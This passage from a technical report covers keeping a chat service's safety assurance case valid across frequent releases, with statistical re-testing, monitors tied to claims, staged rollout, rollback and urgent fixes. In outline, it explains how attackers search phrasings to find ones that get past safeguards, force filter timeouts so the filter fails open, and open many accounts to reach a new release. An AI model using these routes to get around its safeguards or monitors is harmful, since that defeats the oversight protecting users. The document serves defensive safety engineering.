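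If the error rates did carry over, they would be too high for a language model to do this work alone. If each weekly release had three real effects, there would be 156 a year. A tool that found 87.1% would miss about 20, and one that found 95.8% would miss six or seven.

The chat company could reduce this risk by having a language model add to the flags that a method such as GSN-IA produces. A model that read both the new schema and the routing rules might flag a rule that still refers to "weapons", even if nobody had recorded the link. It could also sort the flags so that reviewers see the most likely effects first, while the others stay on the list.

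Before relying on the model, the company could test it on past releases with known effects, including release 41. The company would have to repeat this test whenever it changed the model.

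## How much re-testing a new release needs

Once engineers know which tests to repeat after a release, they have to decide how large each test should be. A small test can miss a dangerous fault, and a large one may not finish before the next release.

### What a clean result proves

The chat company's main claim, G0, is that at most 1 in 1,000 serious harmful requests succeed. Even if engineers send the service n such requests and none succeeds, the true failure rate may be above zero, because a service that rarely fails will often pass a short test.

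If the failure rate is p, a single test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n trials would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces its formal treatment to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule is slightly too cautious for very small tests. For 0 failures in 20 trials, it gives an upper bound of 15%, while *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an exact bound of 13.9%.

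| Claim about the failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 20 | 59 |
| At most 1 in 100 | 299 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| At most 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

G0 therefore requires about 3,000 clean tests of each release for each category, or about 30,000 if there are ten serious categories.

A good release could easily fail such a test. The company calculates that about 0.35 in 1,000 serious requests succeed, which is well within the limit. At that rate, 3,000 tests would produce at least one failure about 65% of the time. For a release that good to pass nine times out of ten, the company would need to run about 13,200 tests and allow up to seven failures.

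Testing the parts separately takes much less work. G1 is the claim that the classifier catches at least 95% of serious requests, and 59 tests without a miss would be enough to support it. But the company then depends on the reasoning that connects the parts to G0, including the assumption that the safeguards do not fail together.

### Representative and independent tests

The rule of three assumes that the test requests come in the same mix as the requests the service will receive. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a service will fail. Testers looking for faults choose hard cases, so the rate at which they cause failures is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once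 in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those would improve reliability less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

A rare fault can matter a great deal when attackers are searching for it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 phrasings of a dangerous request gets past the safeguards. A test of 3,000 random phrasings would find none that work about 74% of the time. An attacker whose program tries 10,000 phrasings has a 63% chance of finding one, and can then reuse it and post it online. Nearly every attempt by people who copy it will succeed, although the service hasn't changed.

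A test that finds no failures therefore supports a claim only about requests chosen in a stated way, such as a fixed mix of ordinary requests and known attack methods. Zhao holds that security needs its own argument, separate from claims about reliability. The company still needs people who try to invent new attacks.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose testers write 100 attacks and reword each one 30 times. If the service treats all rewordings of an attack alike, the 3,000 prompts count as only 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. In practice, rewording makes some difference. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of the prompts changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The 3,000 prompts are then equivalent to between 100 and 3,000 independent tests. To narrow that range, the company would have to measure how often rewordings of the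 same attack get different results.

Test results also depend on how reliably failures are detected. If the model that marks the answers detects only half of the dangerous ones, 3,000 clean results support a limit of 2 in 1,000, instead of the 1 in 1,000 that perfect marking would support.

### Errors that build up over 52 releases

Suppose the company's test wrongly reports a problem in 5% of good releases. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of weekly releases is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and the company should expect two or three. Engineers may respond by repeating a failed test until it passes, which also gives unsafe releases extra chances to pass.

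The more dangerous error is to approve an unsafe release. With 3,000 clean tests, a release that fails at exactly 1 in 1,000 still has a 5% chance of approval. To keep the chance of any such approval below 5% for the whole year, the chat company can divide the 5% among the 52 releases and allow each about 0.1%. This makes the standard for each release 52 times stricter but only raises the number of clean tests it needs from about 3,000 to about 6,900. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to programs that repeatedly improve themselves, requiring that the error levels of all the rounds add up to no more than the overall limit.

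Small losses can also add up when engineers compare each release only with the one before. No test can show that two releases are exactly equal, so engineers usually count a new release as no worse if its loss is within a set limit, called the non-inferiority margin. With a margin of 0.5 percentage points, a classifier that caught 97% of serious requests in January could lose half a point in each of 52 weekly releases, pass every comparison, and catch only 71% by the end of December.

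Medical researchers call this biocreep. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, explains that it happens when researchers show that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and later that drug C is not much worse than drug B, but nobody compares C with A. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial.

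The loss of 26 points is a worst case, because some releases will improve the classifier. But the gains and losses may not cancel out. Users complain more about harmless requests being blocked than about dangerous ones getting through, so engineers are under more pressure to loosen a guardrail than to tighten it. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated repeated updates to medical software. Biocreep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approved updates, occurred regularly under policies that did not control the error rate. Two policies that did control it limited biocreep and still approved most of the useful updates that the looser policies did.

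*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that standard methods for controlling errors across many updates assume that the data distribution stays the same. Attackers break that assumption when they change tactics.

Careless testing makes biocreep more likely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%, because the two groups become more alike. A routing mistake that sent a tenth of the new release's test requests to the old release would have a similar effect.

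The remedy is a fixed baseline. Drug researchers use one when they base the margin partly on the original trials that compared drug A with a placebo. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains that regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the established drug's effect. The chat company could compare every release with release 40 and allow a total loss of two points. The fixed threshold in G1 works in much the same way. A classifier that starts at 97% can lose half a point four times, but a fifth loss takes it below 95%.

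Engineers have to maintain the baseline. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses scores that shift because the model marking the tests has changed. Engineers can save release 40's answers and have the current marker re-score them alongside the new ones. When the company changes its definition of a dangerous answer, it may need a new baseline. It should then record how much performance the service has already lost, because otherwise every new baseline allows another two-point drop.

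### Comparing two releases on the same prompts

Showing that a new release's catch rate has fallen by less than half a percentage point takes a large test. Suppose the old and new classifiers both catch 97% of serious requests, and engineers test each on its own random set of prompts. They need about 14,400 prompts per classifier to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that any drop is smaller than half a point. One set may happen to contain harder prompts than the other, and only a large sample averages this out.

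If both classifiers get the same prompts, neither has an easier test. A prompt that both get right, or both get wrong, shows no change. The result depends on the prompts where only one of them is right, and the number needed is roughly

n ≈ 6.2 × d / m²

where d is the share of prompts on which exactly one classifier is right and m is the margin. The 6.2 comes from the 95% confidence and the 80% chance of success. If d is 1% and m is 0.5%, n is about 2,500.

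How much pairing reduces n depends on how similar the two classifiers' errors are. If their errors were unrelated, exactly one would be right on about 5.8% of the prompts, and n would be about 14,400 again. Pairing therefore helps more after a small change than after a large one, such as a new underlying model that fixes many of the old classifier's errors but makes many new ones.

A paired test can also save labour when people have to mark the answers. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) gives each prompt a score of 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. If both versions give the same final answer, the score is 0, so nobody has to mark that prompt. For the rest, a language model predicts the score and people check a sample.

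Zhou and colleagues found that checking only the prompts on which the language model has low confidence can backfire, because a single high-confidence mistake can greatly change the estimate. Their method also checks some of the high-confidence predictions, and it needed fewer human labels than the alternatives on two question-answering datasets. It is uncertain whether the method would do as well with dangerous answers, which are much rarer than wrong ones.

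### Checking the results as they arrive

Engineers naturally look at the results before a test has finished. If they apply an ordinary statistical test after every few results and stop at the first alarm, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions. They checked for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version, using tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. Their own sequential test, which allows checking at any time, raised none.

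A tester can build a sequential test as a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and bets on each result against the claim that the new release is acceptable. If the claim is true, the bets are fair at best, so the tester cannot expect to make money. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks the results. Raising an alarm at $20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Wang et al. and Zhou et al. both use tests of this kind.

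Lindon and colleagues, who worked at Netflix, instead calculated a band of uncertainty around the measurements for each version, wide enough to be valid at every moment of the test. An alarm goes off when the bands no longer overlap. If the bands show that any difference between the versions is smaller than a tolerance the engineers chose beforehand, the test ends and the release passes.

Netflix gave some randomly chosen users a new version of its app and others the old one. In one case, the test took about 65 seconds to detect a longer delay before videos started. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a fall in the number of videos that started successfully. Netflix's existing method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

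This flexibility makes the band wider. By Lindon and colleagues' formulas, after 3,000 observations it is nearly twice as wide as a band meant for a single look at the data. Detecting a small difference can therefore take three or four times as much data, though a large fault will show up long before a single-look test would have ended.

The chat company can't expect to find dangerous answers in 11 seconds. Netflix's app constantly and automatically reports whether a video has started. After release 41, ten dangerous answers a day reached users, but the company could have known only if somebody had read them. Sequential tests would help the company more before a release, when testers could stop marking answers as soon as the result was clear.

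### How far the old version's record counts

The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). Under this rule, a million requests handled well by release 40 would not count as evidence for a changed release 41, though engineers may feel that the new release should need less testing. Salako et al. consider the rule too severe because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say how much the old record is worth.

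Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, offer a way to calculate it. An old system A fails on a random request with unknown probability p_A, and its replacement B fails with unknown probability p_B. The assessor states two beliefs:

- From A's record, the assessor is 99% confident that p_A is at most 0.001.
- From what is known about the change, the assessor is confident to degree c that p_B is no greater than p_A.

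B then passes n independent, representative tests. Many different sets of beliefs about p_A and p_B fit these two statements. The method uses whichever one gives the highest expected failure rate for B, so the answer errs on the side of caution. With c at 90%, the results are:

| Clean tests of the new system | Highest expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.513% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
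| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Littlewood and colleagues chose these inputs only for illustration. After ten clean tests, someone who had no earlier record and began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect a failure rate of about 8%. Using the old record reduces that to about 0.5%. After 1,000 clean tests, both approaches give about 0.1%, so the old record no longer helps.

With the old record, the figure also never falls below 0.1%, however many tests B passes, because the two beliefs allow for A failing exactly 1 time in 1,000 and B being no better. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs a stronger belief about A, such as some probability that it never fails. That may be reasonable for a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but not for a classifier built on a language model.

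The hardest input to justify is c. If the assessor were only 50% confident that B is no worse, the same formula would give about 2.8% after ten clean tests, more than five times as high. Salako and colleagues list several possible grounds for confidence, including better development methods, repairs to known faults and an added safety check. The added check is among the strongest because, if it works independently and can only block requests, any request that gets past the new system would also have got past the old one.

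Retraining a classifier gives much weaker grounds for confidence. The GPT-3.5 updates that Ma, Yang and Kästner studied lowered accuracy more often than not, so setting c at 90% would require strong evidence from the particular update. Confidence can also be misplaced. Before release 41, the engineers might well have been 95% sure that splitting one category into two would do no harm.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is too optimistic for assessors to start with their beliefs about A and update them as B passes tests, even if they are certain that B is no worse than A. B might improve on A only in the cases where A was very bad, and only enough to pass the tests while still failing too often.

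### When a test set wears out

Using the same prompts every week saves a lot of work. Wang and colleagues tested this on six recorded series in which a model rewrote its own instructions over several rounds. By reusing scores from earlier rounds, their method decided each round after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores and made no wrong decisions. However, its guarantee covers only the tasks in the test, while a safety case must also cover untested requests.

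A test set becomes less reliable when developers fit their releases to it, which can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose the company trains 20 classifiers that would each catch 95% of serious requests in real use, tests them all on the same 3,000 prompts and releases the one with the highest score. If their errors are unrelated, luck alone will raise the winner's score to about 95.7% on average.

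Training on the failed prompts does more damage to the evidence. The old classifier missed 90 of the 3,000 prompts in E1. If engineers add those 90 to the training data, the new classifier may score nearly 100% on E1 but still miss as many new requests as before. The E1 score would then be useless as evidence for G1.

*A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) gives two ways to prevent overfitting to a test set: use each set only once, or keep it completely hidden from developers. A new set every week is safest but takes a lot of work. If each prompt takes one minute to write and label, 3,000 prompts take 50 hours. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) presents a system that automatically tests each new version of a model with statistical guarantees, and treats the labelling effort as a central practical problem.

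A compromise is to reuse a hidden test set but reveal very little about the results. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops procedures that tell the developer only whether a change has passed. This reveals far less than a list of results for 3,000 prompts, which would show the developer exactly what to fix. Because each verdict is either pass or fail, statisticians can map the possible sequences of verdicts as a tree and set the thresholds so that the error rate stays controlled along every branch.

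Engineers need more than a pass-or-fail result to repair a failed release, so the company can keep two sets of test prompts: an open set that engineers use to find and fix faults, and a hidden set that another team uses to approve releases. It can also replace a quarter of the hidden prompts each month and compare scores on the old and new ones. If a classifier catches 98% of the old prompts but only 93% of equally difficult new ones, the old prompts now overstate its performance.

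### Exercises that take longer than a week

The red team's exercise, E3, takes too long to run between weekly releases, and no statistical method can change that. Studies that measure whether a chatbot helps volunteers with a dangerous task can take even longer. Zhao suggests running a new full test campaign after a material change instead of after every release, with lighter monitoring between campaigns.

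The company should decide what counts as a material change before a deadline puts it under pressure. It might carry E3 over to a new release only if all of these conditions hold:

- The output filter, its threshold and the models whose answers it reads are unchanged.
- The definitions of dangerous content cover everything they covered during the exercise.
- The service accepts no new kinds of input, such as voice messages.
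- The filter still catches at least 90% of the dangerous answers written for requests that the current classifier misses.
- Nobody has published a new method of attack that the red team did not try.

If one condition fails, a short test campaign aimed at the change may be enough. Its value depends on how well it separates a weak filter from a strong one. In an example from Kaur, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one, so a single failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. Testers using ordinary prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence. If the campaign is equally likely to succeed against both systems, its failure gives no evidence about whether the system is safe.

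The chat company could test its own red team by giving the testers several copies of the filter, some deliberately weakened, and seeing which ones they break in two days. If they break most of the weakened copies and few of the sound ones, a two-day exercise is a reasonable check on a small change.

Red teams choose each attack based on the results of the last one, which violates the assumptions of ordinary statistical tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) provides tests that limit the false-alarm rate no matter how testers choose their attacks or when they stop. A team that finds nothing could still have missed an attack method that another team would have tried.

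Even if all five conditions hold, the exercise loses value as attackers gain experience with the service. A company that runs E3 four times a year will make about 13 releases per exercise. For each release, the case should state which version the red team attacked, what has changed since, and the date when the company will stop relying on the result.

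## Release checks, staged rollout and rollback

Companies that release software often use a pipeline, the mostly automatic steps that turn new code into a running service. The chat company can build its assurance case into this pipeline, so a release that undermines a claim stops before it reaches most users.

### One release through the pipeline

The steps could look like this:

| Step | What it reads | What stops the release |
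|---|---|---|
| Build | Code, models, settings and policy schema | A component that nobody can identify |
| Schema check | The schema's labels and the router's rules | A serious label without a routing rule |
| Staleness check | The input manifests of E1, E2 and E3, and the versions in the release | A test without a manifest |
| Re-tests | The flagged tests and the thresholds in G1, G2 and G3 | A result below its threshold |
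| Human decision | Any claim still in doubt | No signature from a reviewer |
| Staged rollout | Measurements from a small share of traffic | A measurement outside its limit |

The build step packs schema 8, classifier 13, router 9 and output filter 4 into one bundle and records a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The schema check then compares the schema's categories with the router's rules, which takes less than a second. It stops release 41 because the router has no rule for "chemical weapons" or "other weapons".

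Engineers add the two rules, creating router 10, and resubmit the release. It passes the schema check, and the staleness check flags all three tests. E2 takes seconds to repeat. For E1, people relabel the prompts about weapons, and classifier 13 catches 97% of the 3,000 prompts, which is enough for G1.

Instead of repeating E3, testers write a dangerous answer to each of the 90 prompts that the classifier missed. The filter catches 84 of these answers, or 93%, but with so few answers the true rate could be as low as 87%, and G3 requires 90%. Lowering the threshold in G3 to 85% would allow about 0.52 in 1,000 serious requests to succeed, which is within the limit in G0, but it would use up some of the margin that other teams may need. A reviewer approves the change and records the reason.

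In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Xiaofei Zhao suggests making such a review a digitally signed entry in the case, so the pipeline can require a signature as well as good test results. A broken test should also stop the release, or the pipeline could repeat the fault in NVIDIA's toolkit that counted an unreadable reply as a pass.

The company then starts a staged rollout, giving the release to 1% of users for a day, then to 10%, 50% and finally everyone. Until the rollout ends, both releases run side by side. If engineers updated the classifier and the router separately, the new classifier could send the label "chemical weapons" to the old router, and the fault would return until the rollout ended. Each request should therefore be handled entirely within one bundle.

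### Published designs

Researchers have proposed several pipelines of this kind, mostly for vehicles and industrial machines. *Continuous Deployment for Dependable Systems with Continuous Assurance Cases* (Warg, Blom and colleagues, 2019) proposes that each component have its own contracts and its own fragment of the case, and that assessors review the case as it grows. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the public report of a Swedish project on automated vehicles, adds that engineers should plan how the case will change whenever they plan a change to the product. Under that rule, the policy team would have had to list the claims affected by splitting "weapons" before anyone retrained the classifier.

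Zeller (2021), in *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps*, called the methods and tools in early proposals, including this one, "very abstract and immature". The paper outlines a more concrete pipeline at Siemens. A program generates fault trees from a model of the system, then uses them to generate tests that deliberately introduce faults to check whether the safety mechanisms respond correctly and in time. It then assembles the safety case from the results.

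People still identify the hazards by hand before Zeller's pipeline starts, so a release that creates a new kind of hazard could pass every step. Zeller also points out that if nobody reviews a tool's results, someone has to show that the tool is trustworthy. The chat company's schema check is such a tool. At CrowdStrike, a checking program that shared the software's wrong assumption let the faulty file through.

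Xiaofei Zhao's framework turns the case into a graph that a program can read. Each entry has six fields:

- an identifier for the property
- a description in words
- the metric
- its value
- the evidence, including a hash of the component tested
- the context

Each component has an entry that identifies it by a hash, and other entries can depend on that entry. When a component changes, the program rechecks only the entries that depend on it, directly or indirectly, and an automatic gate blocks the release if the results break a stated policy. A hash is safer than a version number because a supplier can publish two different builds under the same number, as BerriAI did.

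The framework also calculates new values from old ones. For example, if a chatbot's knowledge base has 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate and engineers add 2,000 that are 80% accurate, the program takes the weighted average, 92%, without a new test. This works for documents, but safeguards are harder to combine. For two models that vote, Xiaofei Zhao suggests using the lower of their scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 would give 0.6, and calls this conservative. But if both models have to be right and they fail on different inputs, the true figure could be as low as 0.4.

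*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* divides the work into three phases: design, operation and later changes. For the design phase, the researchers built a plug-in that reruns a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, and rewrites the safety argument with the results. The plug-in runs when someone saves the file that lists the properties to check. As described, it does not run when an engineer changes only the robot's model, so the engineer would have to start it some other way.

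| Design | What exists | What it was tried on | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warg and colleagues | A work process | Examples from automated driving; the project did less testing with prototype tools than planned | No results for the process in the project's report |
| Zeller | An outline that joins existing methods | No trial reported | Nothing |
| Xiaofei Zhao | A prototype | One illustrative chatbot | No comparison with other methods |
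| *Towards Continuous Assurance* | The design phase only | A scenario with a robot that inspects nuclear stores | Properties of the robot's model, but not time saved or faults caught |

*Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation* reports a case study in which frequent revision helped the people involved share problems across different stages of the software's life cycle. That result is useful, but it gives little indication of how many bad releases a gate would stop. The chat company would have to measure that itself, for example by sending deliberately faulty releases through its pipeline.

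Running traditional safety assurance methods more often is unlikely to work. *DevOps Safety*, a position paper by Cassel, Beckman and colleagues from Swedish vehicle companies and research, estimates that combining frequent releases with traditional safety assurance would mean waits of many months at best and years at worst.

### Monitors attached to claims

Some faults appear only in real traffic, so the case also needs measurements from the running service, such as the safety performance indicators that UL 4600 requires. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines an indicator as a metric, a threshold, and an exposure, which is the period or number of events to count over. One of its examples is a limit of one aircraft running off the side of the runway in a million taxi operations.

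An indicator for the chat company's router could be:

- Metric: the number of requests with a serious label that go to any model other than the stricter one
- Threshold: zero
- Exposure: every hour of traffic

Engineers would attach the indicator to G2, the claim that every request with a serious label reaches the stricter model. The service gets 2,000 requests about weapons a day, or one every 43 seconds on average. If the original release 41 had gone to everyone at once, the indicator would probably have raised an alarm within a few minutes. In a rollout to 1% of users, the first request about weapons would have arrived after about 72 minutes on average.

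The monitor must take its list of serious labels from the classifier's schema. If it took the list from the router's rules, it would look for "weapons", find no requests with that label and report no problem. A daily count of requests labelled "weapons" that reach the stricter model would cause false alarms, because the label no longer exists and the count would stay at zero even after a correct repair.

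Even a well-designed router indicator supports only G2. If the classifier mistakes a question about nerve agents for chemistry homework, the request doesn't get a serious label and the indicator misses it. To monitor G1, people would have to read a sample of the requests that the classifier labeled harmless.

An alarm also has to change the status of the claims above it. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) colour each claim green, orange or red according to live data and pass the colours up the argument. Under their strict rule, one red claim makes the claim above it red. Under their permissive rule, a claim does not turn red while any claim supporting it is green. The company needs the strict rule because G0 depends on G1, G2 and G3 together. Under the permissive rule, G0 would not have turned red after release 41, because G1 was still green.

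The idea of updating a case from operating data goes back at least to *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015). Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* describes the cycle, in which engineers identify what the case is uncertain about, monitor it, analyse the data and respond. Rules written in advance can automate part of the response. One example rule removes a branch of the argument if air traffic becomes too dense for the branch's assumptions. Another gives an engineer an urgent task when confidence in a claim falls below a set level. Removing a branch makes the case more accurate but doesn't make the system safer, so each rule also needs an action such as stopping the rollout.

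Indicators can reveal slow changes as well as sudden ones. Denney and Pai describe an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer itself along the runway centreline. A backup takes over if the network loses the line, and it worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. Airport staff then let the aircraft drift further before the backup takes over, so that more aircraft can use the runway. By the original definition, the backup now fails in 4 of 10 operations. The estimated chance of running off the runway rises by about half but stays in the same risk category. After staff also delay the emergency brakes, the estimated chance is 15 times the original and above the acceptable level, even though there may not have been any accidents.

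The numbers are illustrative, and Denney and Pai acknowledge doubts about calculating the probabilities of such rare events. But their advice to keep the original metric after loosening a safeguard applies to guardrails. If engineers raise the score at which the filter blocks an answer from 0.8 to 0.85, they should keep counting the answers that the old setting would have blocked. Otherwise, the monitor will stop counting answers that score between 0.8 and 0.85.

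There is little practical experience with any of this. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that work alongside people, found that practical applications "remain scarce". Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) also describes safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as conceptual and not yet operational. This may be easier for a chat service, since the company can log every routing decision on its own servers.

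### Harms too rare for a small rollout

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad release, but it may not reveal the harm. After the original release 41, ten dangerous answers a day reached users. At 1% of traffic, that would be one every ten days. A one-day trial would have a 90% chance of ending without a dangerous answer, and even if there were one, somebody would have to read it and recognise it.

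Waiting longer does not help much. To support G0 for weapons alone, the company would need about 3,000 requests without a success, which would take 150 days at 20 requests a day. The rollout therefore can't replace the tests before release.

It is better to measure problems that occur earlier and more often, such as misrouted requests or answers the output filter blocks. After release 41, at 10% of traffic, the filter would have blocked about nine dangerous answers about weapons per day, compared with one every five or six days before the release. Engineers can check such counts as they arrive if they use a sequential test.

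The company can also use shadow testing, which runs the new classifier and router on a copy of all traffic while the old release still answers users. Within a day, this would have revealed 2,000 requests about weapons that the old router sent to the stricter model and the new one sent to the ordinary model. Shadow testing uses extra computing power but exposes no user to the new release. It can't show how attackers would adapt, because they never see the new release's answers.

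A small rollout protects less against attackers than against accidents. If the company assigns 1% of accounts to the new release at random, someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting the release on at least one of them. If the release has a weakness, that person can start exploiting it on the first day.

### Rolling back after a schema change

Rollback means returning to an earlier release. It is often the fastest repair, but a change of schema can make it dangerous.

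Suppose the service saves the label of each conversation so that follow-up questions go to the same model. After the repaired release 41 has run for a day, many saved conversations have the label "chemical weapons". Engineers then find an unrelated fault and go back to release 40. Its router has no rule for the new label, so it sends follow-up questions in those conversations to the ordinary model, which is the same fault the engineers had already fixed.

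The company can avoid this by spreading the change over three releases:

1. The router gets rules for the two new labels and keeps the rule for "weapons".
2. The classifier starts to use the new labels.
3. Once no saved conversation has the label "weapons", engineers remove the old rule.

At each point, the company can go back one release without losing a rule it needs, but going back two may still be unsafe. The pipeline can check the one-release rollback before each rollout by running E2 on the previous release with labels that the new one has saved.

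Some changes are harder to reverse. If a new schema merges "fraud" and "identity theft" into "financial crime", the old router cannot determine from the new label which of the two a saved conversation was about. The company would have to store the old label alongside the new one for as long as it might need to roll back.

The old release also needs current evidence. If the company rents its stricter model from a supplier, and the supplier has updated it since release 40, the tests of release 40 are stale even though every file in the bundle is the same. The pipeline should therefore run its staleness check on the old release before a rollback is needed.

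Rollback helps only if the release caused the problem. In Xiaofei Zhao's chatbot example, the share of answers with factual errors rises from 2% to 5% after several weeks. The policy sends an alert at 3% and automatically restores the previous version above 4%. The likely cause is that users have started asking about new topics that the knowledge base covers poorly. The previous version may cover them no better, and engineers who see that the rollback has succeeded might stop looking for the cause.

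### When a safeguard cannot run

When a guardrail fails open, letting unchecked text through, the effect on the case depends on who causes the failures.

Suppose the output filter times out on 1 answer in 200. If the timeouts are random, the share of serious requests that succeed rises only from 0.35 to 0.36 in 1,000. But attackers who can cause a timeout on purpose would succeed on about 3.5 in 1,000 serious requests, more than three times the limit in G0. A company that relied on the average timeout rate would wrongly conclude that it was within the limit.

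Failing closed has drawbacks too. One user in 200 gets an error, and if the filter crashes completely, everyone does. People who rely on the service for urgent medical information could be harmed, and managers may tell engineers to switch the filter off to get the service running again.

Sometimes a system can take a third option and do less until it has settings that meet its requirements. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes an underwater vehicle that adjusts its speed and sensors as conditions change. If it can't find suitable settings within two seconds, it stops and waits. A currency trading system in the same paper skips the trade.

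The chat company could similarly send a request to the stricter model if the classifier times out. That model would refuse harmless requests more often, but most people would still get an answer. The output filter has no backup, so if it times out, the service should withhold answers in serious categories. If the classifier crashes, the stricter model may be unable to handle all the traffic. The last resort then has to be an error message, because the ordinary model would answer requests that the classifier hadn't checked.

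The case should record these defaults as context, because a supplier or an engineer can change one with a single setting. The pipeline can also test them as Zeller proposes, by switching off each safeguard in a test copy of the service and checking what a user would receive.

### Urgent fixes

Zeller and Warg both give security patches as a reason to speed up assurance. If a service already has a dangerous fault, the harm continues while the fix is being checked.

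Suppose someone posts a phrasing that gets past the filter, and 100 dangerous answers a day reach users. If the normal checks and rollout take five days, 500 get through before the fix is out. With a fast lane, in which the company releases the fix first and completes the review afterwards, the fix could be out in two hours, and only about eight would get through. If 1 in 20 rushed fixes has a fault that lets through 200 dangerous answers a day until the review five days later, that adds 50 on average, for a total of about 58. The normal route would be better only if about half of all rushed fixes were that bad, or if a mistake could do much more harm than the original fault.

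One argument against a fast lane is that people would misuse it. Teams with deadlines have a reason to call their changes urgent, and once a fix is working, there is less pressure to finish the review. An attacker who gains access to the company's systems could also label a malicious change as urgent. CrowdStrike's faulty rule file went out between software releases, through a process similar to a fast lane.

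A bad release can also lose a company more time than it saves. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025), a review of rapid development in automated driving, warns that releasing a system without enough confidence can delay or end a project. It cites an incident after which California's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately withdrew the permits of Cruise, a self-driving car company. The system had not been prepared for the situation it faced, so the incident is weak evidence about rushed fixes, but it shows how quickly a regulator can stop a service.

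How much review a change needs before release depends more on whether it tightens or loosens a safeguard than on how urgent it is. A new rule that can only block more requests is unlikely to produce more dangerous answers, and users will complain if it blocks too much, so a faster release process makes sense. Loosening a safeguard needs more caution because users rarely report dangerous answers that they wanted. Even if a filter is blocking first-aid advice during a disaster, a reviewer should approve the exception before release and limit it to that topic.

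A stricter rule can still crash the filter, or slow it so much that it times out and fails open. Fast-lane releases should therefore go through the schema check, E2, a test under heavy traffic and a short rollout to 1% of users. Together these might take an hour or two. E1 and the human review can follow within a few days.

The company also has to make sure the review happens. If the pipeline removed unreviewed fixes after a week, it would reopen the holes they had closed. It could instead leave each fix in place and block all ordinary releases until someone has finished the review.

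## Arguing from how fast a fault is found and repaired

In an assurance case, a company can accept that its safeguards will sometimes fail and argue that it will find and repair each fault before anyone has time to use it for serious harm. This could suit weekly releases, because one bad release would not make the main claim false.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of argument for a hypothetical developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks users' identities and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It also pays people to report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and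 the classifiers to block the jailbreaks it has learned of.

### Four claims and three policies

The case has one main claim, C0, and three claims that support it:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| C0: The assistant does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above a set limit. | C1, C2 and C3 together |
| C1: The assistant could push the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular route. | Experts' assessment of tests of what the assistant can do |
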